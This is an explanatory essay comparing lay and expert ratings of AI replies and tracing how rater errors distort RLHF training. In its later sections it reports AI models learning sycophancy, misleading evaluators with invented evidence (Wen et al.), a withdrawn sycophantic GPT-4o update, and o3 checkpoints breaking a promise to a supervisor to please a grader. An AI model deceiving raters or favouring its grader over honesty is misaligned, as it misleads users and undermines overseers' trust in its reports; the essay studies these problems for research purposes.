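A chatbot can comfort someone upset about a quarrel without agreeing that the other person was to blame. Chi and colleagues tested whether lay raters notice the difference between comfort and agreement. They showed each of 94 American adults a Reddit post from someone venting or asking for advice, with three replies. The same AI model wrote one reply without special instructions, one in the role of a close friend and one in the role of a licensed therapist. The raters learned only afterwards that the replies came from AI.

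The raters marked each of nine behaviors as present or absent. Three of these count as endorsement: agreeing with the user's explanation of what happened, agreeing with the user's moral judgment of other people, and heightening the emotion. Two annotators from a university's professional counseling program coded 60 of the 90 replies for the same behaviors.

In 30 cases, both annotators found a particular form of endorsement in a reply. A majority of lay raters saw it in 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. A single reply could also account for up to three cases, one for each form of endorsement.

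| Kind of behavior | Lay raters saw it when both experts did | Lay raters saw it when neither expert did | Agreement among lay raters (ICC) | Agreement between the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user | 86% | 41% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Offering another view of events | 67% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 14% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Lay raters often saw comfort where neither expert did, and often missed endorsement that both experts saw. Both mistakes make a reply look better than it is, at least when endorsement is a fault. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated unfairly may deserve to be told so.

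An ICC of 0.08 means a single lay rating of endorsement carried almost no information about the reply. But the experts also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41. Averaging removes some noise, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to count every mismatch as a lay rater's error.

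The lay raters also scored each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend's replies averaged 2.87, the therapist's 2.78, and the replies without a role 2.73. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can miss behavior that a clinician would want to know about. However, the raters may have had little to notice, because in the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the friend role raised endorsement by only about a fifth of a standard deviation and the therapist role lowered it by a tenth.

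These scores also suggest that lay people don't always mark down a reply that challenges the user. The therapist's replies offered other views of events more often or more strongly than the friend's, but were rated almost as helpful. They scored lower for desirability, at 2.67 against 2.93, but the differences between the three roles could have arisen by chance. The raters were judging replies to a stranger, and the person who wrote the post might have reacted differently.

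### Other tests of emotional support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how online crowd workers and trained experts rated several aspects of empathy. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 depending on the aspect, with a median of 0.33. As in the previous comparison, the lay raters were generous, and they tended to see more empathy than the experts did. One proposed reason is that they rated what the writer seemed to intend more than what the message expressed.

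Some training does not necessarily close the gap. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) studied 12 volunteers trained in peer support, which is emotional support from non-clinicians. Each volunteer chatted for about half an hour with an AI model playing a distressed client. Six mental health professionals then watched recordings of the chats.

The volunteers and professionals agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the simulated client seemed natural (kappa −0.24). Their scores for how human and how realistic it seemed were only weakly correlated (0.20 and 0.18), and the volunteers usually gave higher scores. These ratings measure the realism of a simulation, not the quality of advice.

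The professionals' comments on the volunteers' own messages are more relevant. The volunteers said they held back from giving advice, but the professionals repeatedly saw them give it before understanding the problem. The professionals also worried when a volunteer moved quickly to solutions after a possible sign of risk, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these". Only one professional judged each chat, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's taste. Sim and colleagues do not treat the professionals as the standard of correctness, because peer support has different aims from therapy.

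### Medical answers

In medicine, experts can judge an answer's accuracy, which is usually a firmer standard than its empathy. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the AI model GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then chose 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten of these answers without knowing who had written them.

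| Answer | Lay raters who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| By AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| By AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Lay raters trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid, only 8 percentage points below the rate for high-accuracy answers.

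However, an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" even if no physician called it wrong, because it was enough for three of the four to answer "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Six other physicians who rated answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI model's answers and the doctors' answers. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

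The doctors' answers may have done badly partly because they were harder to follow, and it isn't a mistake to prefer the clearer of two acceptable answers. Lay raters scored their own understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 263 questions from a Chinese guidebook for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic bowel conditions. Three specialists and three patients compared the book's answers, most of them written by specialists, with answers from ChatGPT (version 3.5). The specialists rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate.

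The evidence that patients preferred ChatGPT on accuracy was strong (P < 0.001). The evidence that specialists preferred the doctors was weaker (P = 0.02), and Yan and colleagues dismissed a similar result for empathy (P = 0.03) because they had run so many tests. The three specialists also co-wrote the paper. On overall quality, neither group's ratings differed significantly between the doctors and ChatGPT.

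All six raters preferred ChatGPT's answer on 12 questions and the book's answer on 17. If they had chosen by tossing coins, all six would have agreed on about eight questions, so they shared some standards. But they were split on the other 234 questions, so the disagreement was not simply between patients and doctors.

Patients can also agree with physicians on average and still miss potentially harmful answers. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* reports that specialists rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions above those of an expert panel in every category, including empathy, where the averages were 4.49 and 3.07 on a five-point scale. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* that 64 patients also found ChatGPT more empathetic, at 4.18 against 2.70. But the physicians considered a small number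 of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, and the patients did not notice them.

Doctors may be little better than lay people at judging AI answers outside their own specialty. In *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery*, four specialists in kneecap surgery gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 29.3 points. Seven doctors from other fields and six lay people gave them an average of 35.3, with little difference between the doctors and the lay people. Agreement was very high both among the specialists (ICC 0.97) and among the other raters (ICC 0.99), so adding more raters of the same kind would not have revealed the gap.

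Raters with less expertise can also be harsher than experts. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, clinicians who were not experts in inflammatory bowel disease scored answers by humans and ChatGPT lower than the experts did (3.95 vs. 4.32 out of 5). The largest difference was on reliability (3.40 vs. 4.05). People who cannot check an answer may trust it too readily or be too cautious.

### When the two groups agree

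Lay raters and professionals sometimes rank answers the same way. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated both answers to three of the questions. The recruitment notice did not mention AI.

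Both groups rated the AI answers higher on every measure: clarity, answering the question, support, respect and overall liking. The therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. The evidence is much stronger for the public than for the therapists, since most of the therapists' results fell short of the strictest statistical threshold. Still, the therapists tended to prefer the AI answers for all three models.

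The therapists whose answers received lower ratings had written short posts for a public forum, and might have answered their own patients differently. Wang and colleagues also checked every answer for harmful content before the survey, so they did not test whether either group would overlook such content. They caution that a low-rated answer may still have more therapeutic value than a higher-rated one.

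The participants rated the AI answers highly, but they did not seem to trust AI models as a source of help. About three quarters of the public said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist than to an AI model, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice people get in therapy.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, found even closer agreement, this time against the AI model. They used 70 questions about medicines that doctors and medical students had sent to a German hospital's drug information center. Three evaluators with one, four and 23 years of professional experience compared the center's answers with ChatGPT's.

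| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year) | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced (4 years) | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert (23 years) | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The three evaluators' preferences agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943. They agreed much less on whether an answer contained a factual error, with an alpha of 0.486. The beginner also found more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the evaluator with four years of experience did. A developer who collected only preferences would not have seen that the evaluators often disagreed about the facts.

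The beginner was a doctor, so the study does not show what a lay person would have preferred. All three evaluators co-wrote the paper, and they recognized nearly all of ChatGPT's answers as the work of an AI model, so part of their agreement may come from a shared distrust of AI. Distrust can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT made some plain errors. It described an antibiotic ingredient as a sedative and an insulin as a painkiller.

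### What else the ratings may measure

Length may contribute to the high ratings of AI answers, but it does not explain all of them. In one study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, AI answers averaged 211 words and physicians' answers only 52. The AI answers in Wang's study were also longer, so raters may have rewarded detail or apparent effort. But in Shekar's study, the three kinds of answer had similar lengths, and lay people still preferred the accurate AI answers to the doctors'. In Krichevsky's study, the physicians' answers beat ChatGPT's despite being shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186.

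Tone is harder to separate from quality. In Wang's study, the AI answers used more positive language and hedged more, while the therapists more often wrote in the first person. A rater who liked the AI answers may have liked their style, their advice or both. Comparing an AI model's answers with a doctor's changes style and advice at once, so to separate their effects, researchers would need to give the same advice in several styles, or different advice in the same style.

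The studies also used AI models of different ages. Shekar's team used GPT-3, and Yan's and Krichevsky's teams used GPT-3.5. The errors of these older models are a poor guide to those of current ones. Chi and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.6, but they studied emotional support, not medical accuracy. As models make fewer crude mistakes, lay raters will have fewer to miss, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, even for experts.

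Several of the expert standards depend on two or three people, and another panel might have judged differently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports consistent gaps of up to 1.69 points on five-point scales among three psychiatrists who rated the same AI replies. With such small panels, a disagreement between patients and doctors may partly reflect which individuals were chosen.

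A high average agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement about answers that are correct but look wrong to non-experts. Suppose experts approve 100 answers, five of which look harmful to an untrained reader. If lay raters reject 5% of the other 95 and 80% of those five, they will reject about nine answers in total. They would then agree with the experts about 91% of the time, despite rejecting four of the five answers that called for expertise.

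### How often lay raters reject good answers

Most of these comparisons show lay raters overlooking faults. The share of faults they miss does not indicate how often they reject good answers, because a rater who approves every answer misses every fault but never rejects a good answer.

Two of the medical studies allow a rough estimate. In Shekar's experiment, lay people called about 5% of the high-accuracy AI answers invalid. The questions included how a football player should tape his fingers and when to worry about a baby's cough. On everyday questions like these, lay people seldom reject an answer that physicians have approved.

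The figure can be much higher when an answer recommends treatment. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and people with cancer, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists judged whether each reply was accurate, and two cancer patients from a group of twenty rated how trustworthy it was. The researchers removed the chatbot's disclaimers and shuffled the replies to make the source harder to guess.

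Bai and colleagues did not report how many accurate replies the patients distrusted, but their totals put the number within a narrow range. In the consultations about treatment, patients rated 933 of GPT-4's 1,893 replies below "moderately trustworthy", and the oncologists rated only 59 as less than fully accurate. Even if the patients distrusted all 59, the other 874 replies they distrusted were ones the oncologists considered fully accurate. The same arithmetic gives the other ranges in the table.

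| Purpose of the reply | Written by | Fully accurate, according to oncologists | Distrusted by patients | Share of accurate replies that patients distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Physicians | 2,247 of 2,364 | 532 | 18% to 24% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | GPT-4 | 2,184 of 2,364 | 529 | 16% to 24% |
| Deciding on treatment | Physicians | 1,855 of 1,893 | 127 | 5% to 7% |
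| Deciding on treatment | GPT-4 | 1,834 of 1,893 | 933 | 48% to 51% |

Patients therefore distrusted about half of GPT-4's accurate replies about treatment, but only about one in 16 of the physicians'. They trusted GPT-4's explanations about as much as the physicians', so a general dislike of the chatbot's style would not explain the gap well. Patients also rated 52% of GPT-4's replies about treatment "fair" or "poor" for empathy, while the oncologists rated 12% that way. These lay raters were harsher than the experts, unlike the crowd workers who saw more empathy than experts did.

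Patients could distrust a reply without judging it wrong, and some of their distrust may have been reasonable. GPT-4 had only what the patients had written, while the physicians often knew their history. Bai and colleagues describe how a patient being treated for cancer might ask about nausea and receive only dietary advice, when a physician would also consider chemotherapy as a cause. Such a reply could be accurate, and the patient could still be right to want more. Another possible reason for the distrust is that the replies were so long that patients could not find the important part.

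The oncologists rated 98% of GPT-4's replies about treatment as fully complete, while patients rated only 65% as at least moderately complete. The ratings alone don't show whether the patients failed to see that a reply covered what mattered or the oncologists overlooked something the patients needed.

None of the studies described here selected answers for being correct but counterintuitive. Shekar and colleagues sorted answers by accuracy, Chi and colleagues sampled answers by how much they endorsed the user, and the others mostly used whatever questions patients or hospital staff had asked. The survey in which students wanted direct answers and educators wanted hints is more relevant, but participants answered questions about kinds of help and did not grade replies.

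A direct test would start with replies that several experts independently approve for a stated situation but expect lay people to dislike. One candidate is the reply that declines to reassure a person with OCD a sixth time. Researchers would mix these with ordinary correct replies and harmful ones, all similar in length and tone, and ask lay raters to accept or reject each. The ordinary replies would show how often raters reject good advice in general, and the harmful ones would help identify raters who accept everything. How much more often raters reject the counterintuitive replies than the ordinary correct ones would then measure how much they penalize correct actions for looking wrong.

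## What does preference training do with a rater's mistake?

When a lay rater marks down a good exposure therapy session, the mistake can cause harm only if a developer later trains a model on the rating. The standard mathematical account of RLHF is simple enough that we can trace the mistake by hand, from the rater's belief to the trained model's behavior.

### How a choice becomes a reward

Developers usually assume that a rater who compares two options is more likely to pick the better one the further apart they are:

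chance of preferring x to y = σ(β × (G(x) − G(y)))

Here G(x) is the return of option x, the total value of the action and everything that follows from it. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a difference in return into a probability, and β measures how closely the rater's choices follow that difference. When β is 0 the rater picks at random, and when it is very high they almost always pick the better option. When β is 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The examples below use a β of 1 unless they give another value.

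The formula also works backward, so if a rater picks x over y 88% of the time, x must be worth 2 points more to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that, with unlimited comparisons, a developer could recover the difference in return between any two options this way. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, Filan finds it strange to infer exact preferences from how often people make mistakes, and Emmons agrees that the assumption is generous. Real raters are less orderly than the formula assumes, so a problem that arises even under the formula will probably arise with them too.

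Suppose, for illustration, that exposure has a true return of +2 and reassurance a true return of −1 for a person with OCD who has agreed to treatment. A rater who knew these values would see a difference of 3 and prefer exposure 95% of the time. Choosing reassurance the other 5% of the time would do no damage, because the formula already accounts for occasional mistakes.

### When the rater cannot see everything

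Lang and colleagues then consider a rater who sees only part of the trajectory, the full sequence of events that the return is summed over. In their model, the rater assigns a probability to each possible trajectory, given what they saw. The apparent return is the average return across those trajectories, weighted by those probabilities. The rater chooses by the same formula as before, but with apparent returns in place of true ones.

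In the paper's examples, the hidden part is something a software agent did, such as suppressing an error message. The example here treats later outcomes as the hidden part of the trajectory, since even a rater who watches a whole exposure session cannot see them. The mathematics allows this, although Lang and colleagues do not discuss therapy. Emmons told Filan that he thinks of limited reasoning in a similar way, because a person who cannot work out what a scene implies is missing a fact, much like a person who cannot see it. The paper proves nothing specific about limited reasoning.

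Suppose a lay rater watches a therapist decline to comfort a crying patient. The rater thinks this is probably unkind but might be some kind of treatment, and that reassurance will probably bring lasting relief.

| Action | What the lay rater thinks it might be | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% treatment (+2), 80% unkindness (−2) | −1.2 | +2 |
| Reassurance | 90% lasting relief (+1), 10% feeding the fear (−1) | +0.8 | −1 |

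The apparent return of exposure is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2. Exposure looks 2 points worse than reassurance, so this rater prefers exposure only 12% of the time.

The rater's error is the gap between true and apparent return. Exposure has an underestimation error of 3.2, because its true return is higher than its apparent return, and reassurance has an overestimation error of 1.8, because its true return is lower.

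Lang and colleagues assume a single set of true returns that the rater shares, so this rater is wrong only about the probabilities. Their model therefore does not cover disagreements over values, such as those about triage.

In this example, the rater's belief about exposure matters more than the belief about reassurance. If the rater thought exposure was more than 70% likely to be treatment, its apparent return would exceed 0.8 and the rater would usually choose it, even while still wrong about reassurance. But a rater who learned only that reassurance always feeds the fear would estimate its return at −1, still slightly above exposure at −1.2, and would prefer exposure 45% of the time. Teaching raters that a comforting reply is harmful may therefore not be enough if they still think the alternative is cruel.

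### Why more raters do not help

A common way to clean up ratings is to have several people judge the same pair and take the majority verdict. This works well when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes the labels worse when most raters share a mistake.

The table shows how often exposure wins a majority vote. Its experts think exposure has a 95% chance of being treatment and reassurance has a 95% chance of feeding the fear, so the apparent return is 1.8 for exposure and −0.9 for reassurance.

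| Raters per vote | Exposure wins among lay raters | Exposure wins among experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 93.7% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 98.9% |
| 9 | 0.2% | more than 99.9% |

With one lay rater per pair, about one label in eight still favors exposure. With a majority vote of three raters, one in 25 does. The minority labels were the only sign in the data that exposure might be the better choice, and the vote removes most of them.

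Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same statistical point about a different cause, stressful working conditions, which they suggest might shift what raters reward. If those shifts mostly went in one direction, averaging over many labels would not remove them, even if no rater influenced another. This effect of stress is a hypothesis that they propose to test.

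Adding experts helps, but it takes many of them. With the figures above, replacing a lay rater with an expert raises the chance that a label favors exposure by 81.8 percentage points. Experts would have to supply about 47% of the labels (38.1 divided by 81.8) to move the pooled labels from 11.9% to an even split, at which point the reward model would only score the two options equally. For exposure to win three quarters of the comparisons, experts would have to supply 77%.

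Majority voting also reduces the influence of an expert minority. If experts make up 30% of the raters, exposure is chosen in 36% of single labels but only 30% of three-person votes. A developer who wants to keep the experts' signal would do better to record who gave each label than to take a majority vote.

### How training widens the gap

The reward model learns the lay raters' mistake as accurately as it would learn any other pattern in their labels. With enough labels from the lay rater above, it will score reassurance 2 points higher than exposure.

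Developers do not let a model pursue reward without limit, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on a measure of the difference between probability distributions called KL divergence. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the best possible result under this penalty:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(k × reward)

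The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. The number k is the training pressure, and a higher k means a weaker penalty. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, but here β already describes the rater.)

With two replies and a k of 1, the trained model's probability of choosing each reply is the reply's starting probability times the preference probability the reward model assigns it, rescaled so that the two results sum to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this formula. A model that starts out choosing exposure half the time ends up choosing it 12% of the time, the same rate as the raters. If k is above 1, the trained model chooses reassurance more often than the raters did.

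| Training pressure (k) | Chooses exposure, starting from 50% | Average true return, starting from 50% | Average apparent return, starting from 50% | Chooses exposure, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 0.50 | −0.20 | 99% |
| 1 | 12% | −0.64 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 2 | 2% | −0.95 | 0.76 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.2% | −0.99 | 0.80 | 20% |

As optimization pressure increases, the true return falls while the apparent return rises, so a developer who checked progress with more ratings from the same kind of rater would see steady improvement.

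The last column shows that a model that almost always takes the right action at the start of training takes longer to shift away from it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the size of the shift depends on how evenly the starting model is split between the two kinds of reply. The danger is therefore greatest where the model is about equally likely to give either one.

A lost action can also be hard to bring back. If a reply's starting probability is zero, no reward can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* treats this as an extreme case in which the model drops a minority view completely. Language models seldom assign a reply a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. Suppose a developer trains on lay ratings at a pressure of 3, notices the problem, and trains the resulting model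 again on the experts' labels at a pressure of 1. Exposure would recover from 0.2% to only about 4%. Training the original model on the experts' labels instead would bring it to 94%.

These calculations assume unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Real reward models are approximate, and they also generalize from the rated pairs to situations no rater saw, which the formula leaves out. For example, a reward model trained on ratings that mark down exposure therapy for OCD may or may not also mark down a strict physiotherapist.

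### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give names to two ways in which a model can score well with a rater while doing worse in fact. Both definitions compare the trained model's policy (its way of choosing actions) with a reference policy, which is the one with the highest true return. They rest on a simple identity:

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

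A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

Their main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when the trained policy has the highest possible apparent return but not the highest true return, and the policy with the highest true return does not have the highest apparent return. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that raters choose by the formula above, that the developer has unlimited comparisons and fits them as if the raters had seen everything, and that the same events always look the same to the rater.

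The identity explains why the theorem is true. The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the reference. The two errors account for the gap between apparent and true return, so either the overestimation error rose or the underestimation error fell. If overestimation rose, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. If underestimation fell, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

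Always reassuring meets both definitions at once. The reference policy here is always using exposure.

| | Always exposure | Always reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| True return | +2 | −1 |
| Apparent return | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 1.8 |
| Underestimation error | 3.2 | 0 |

Overestimation rises from 0 to 1.8 and apparent return rises from −1.2 to 0.8, which together are deceptive inflation. Underestimation falls from 3.2 to 0 and true return falls from 2 to −1, which together are overjustification.

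A model can be "deceptive" under this definition without intending anything. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the model, and that trial and error is enough to produce deceptive behavior. A chatbot can learn to reassure people because reassurance scored well, without representing the rater's beliefs at all.

When Lang and colleagues wrote about "overjustification", they had in mind a model that spends effort on showing its work, like a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to describe what they did and leaves no time to plan what comes next. Emmons compares it to a child who carries the broom through the living room so that the parents will see the cleaning. The definition also covers the chatbot that always reassures, even though it doesn't show anyone its work. It avoids being underestimated by giving up the action that people underestimate.

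Lang and colleagues reproduced the student's kind of overjustification in a small simulation with an artificial rater. A software agent had to install a package called NumPy. The best policy was to use the default settings, which print nothing if the installation succeeds. When the rater gave only a 10% chance that an empty log meant success, the agent learned a worse policy that looked better to the rater, which was to install the package with long progress messages that the rater did not want to read. When the rater put that chance at 90%, the agent learned to skip the installation, which met both definitions.

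The two simulations also show that suspicion doesn't solve the problem. A trusting rater got an agent that did no work, and a suspicious one got an agent that wasted effort on proof. Filan describes overjustification as the downside of guarding against deception. Emmons agrees in part, but he is also hopeful, because the same incentive that leads a model to hide its failures leads it to reveal what it did well. A chatbot that briefly explains why it won't answer a sixth time may gain more from being understood than it loses by explaining.

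The theorem does not predict how often any of this happens. If a rater underestimates exposure but still ranks it above everything else, the policy with the highest apparent return also has the highest true return, and training does no harm. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, so the same problem can arise without a separate reward model.

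### Approval without better answers

Several studies and one well-known product failure show real models moving toward what raters approve of. Most of them provide little evidence about whether models also stop taking correct actions that raters mistakenly mark down.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments on reading questions and programming, training raised the rate at which people approved answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to read.

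The published totals also allow a rough estimate of the change in how often people rejected correct answers. Evaluators make errors by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the share of all answers that were correct but rejected rose by half the difference between the rise in errors and the rise in approvals. On the reading task with a reward model built for it, errors rose by 15.6 points and approvals by 6.0, so correct but rejected answers rose by about 5 points. In the other two setups, they changed by a point or less. Most of the rise in errors therefore came from people accepting wrong answers. The 5-point rise is in correct answers that evaluators rejected after training, so it does not show that the model stopped giving such answers.

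*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, questions the experiment itself. It reports that the code cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The critics reran one of the three setups with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

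Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long text either. They added that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is under normal conditions.

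Both sets of results fit the hidden-information account above. A reward model without access to the story can reward only what sounds right, so the language model learns to sound right. When the critics withheld the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original experiment is best read as a case of training with a badly informed grader, on models that are small by current standards.

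OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to real users and withdrew it in April 2025. According to OpenAI, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The automated tests also looked good. The testers who felt something was off were experienced designers of model behavior, not clinicians. They were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

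OpenAI now says it was a mistake to launch despite the testers' doubts, and has promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. Users click thumbs up or down according to apparent return, and in this episode the model gained approval while its advice got worse. Each reply that fueled someone's anger presumably replaced a more balanced one, but OpenAI published no figures on what the model stopped saying.

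Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model can act on its beliefs about what the grader wants. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because a model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader as long as the grader rewards good service.

The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy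 then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This trend is an average over 14 sets of coding tasks, and its strength varied from task to task.

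A model like this could give up an expert-correct action that no rater had marked down, because it expected raters to dislike it. It might also guess wrong about what raters want, like the pediatricians who prescribed antibiotics to satisfy parents. But the experiment does not show this happening with human raters. The grader was an automated code checker, the experimenters had planted the model's beliefs, and the model had not yet had the safety training that a released version would get. Keeping the promise was arguably correct, and the late version usually broke it in one condition, but no rater had mistaken honesty for something harmful.

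### Evidence that training costs correct answers

To show that training on mistaken ratings removes correct actions, a study would have to trace the mistake from the labels to the reward model and then to the trained model's behavior. Existing work covers some of these steps.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the labels in a dataset where people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the removal made the remaining panel stricter. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's age, politics or other characteristics, which rules out simple screening.

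The result shows how much a verdict can depend on who remains in the panel. The study had no expert standard, so it does not show which verdicts were right, and the researchers trained no model on the filtered labels. For actions that are right but look wrong, the filter could make the labels less accurate. In the OCD example, a lay rater with a β of 2 instead of 1 has the same beliefs but applies them more consistently. That rater prefers exposure 2% of the time instead of 12%, so a developer who kept the most consistent lay raters would strengthen the mistake.

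Shapira and colleagues come closest to showing that correct answers are lost, because they tested both reward models and behavior on questions with known answers. In their prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

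They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, as a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement with the user's mistake on the large minority of prompts where agreement had scored higher, and to more corrections on the rest. The language model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

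The researchers did not trace the reward models' scores back to particular raters, so misjudgment by lay people is a likely but unproven source of the tilt. Correcting someone about a trivia question is also a mild case. Few people would call it cruel, though they might say that of a therapist who lets a patient cry. Raters might penalize that therapist's reply more heavily, or a reward model might have learned enough about exposure therapy from other examples to score it fairly. A test would need to score pairs like the two replies about the door handle with the same reward models, and have OCD specialists decide which reply in each pair is correct.

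## Do expert raters solve the problem?

An OCD specialist can judge the two replies about the door handle better than most people, having seen some patients come back every week with the same question and others learn to leave it unanswered and recover. Lay raters lack this experience, so hiring specialists is the obvious remedy for bad ratings. How well it works depends on whether the specialists are right and how their knowledge reaches the model.

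### How expert knowledge enters training

The simplest method is to have specialists compare pairs of replies, as lay raters do, and fit the reward model to their choices. But a choice does not record the reason for it. If a specialist prefers a reply that declines to reassure someone with OCD, the reward model might learn that repeated reassurance is bad for people with OCD, or only that short replies are good. Lay raters' labels can also outweigh the specialists'. In the worked example of a therapist and a crying patient, experts had to supply nearly half the labels before exposure scored as high as reassurance.

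Specialists can instead write a rubric that states the reasons for their judgments. Someone else can then grade the replies, because writing the rubric takes most of the expertise. A person with no training can check whether a reply promises that the user is safe, even if they would not have guessed that the promise should lose points.

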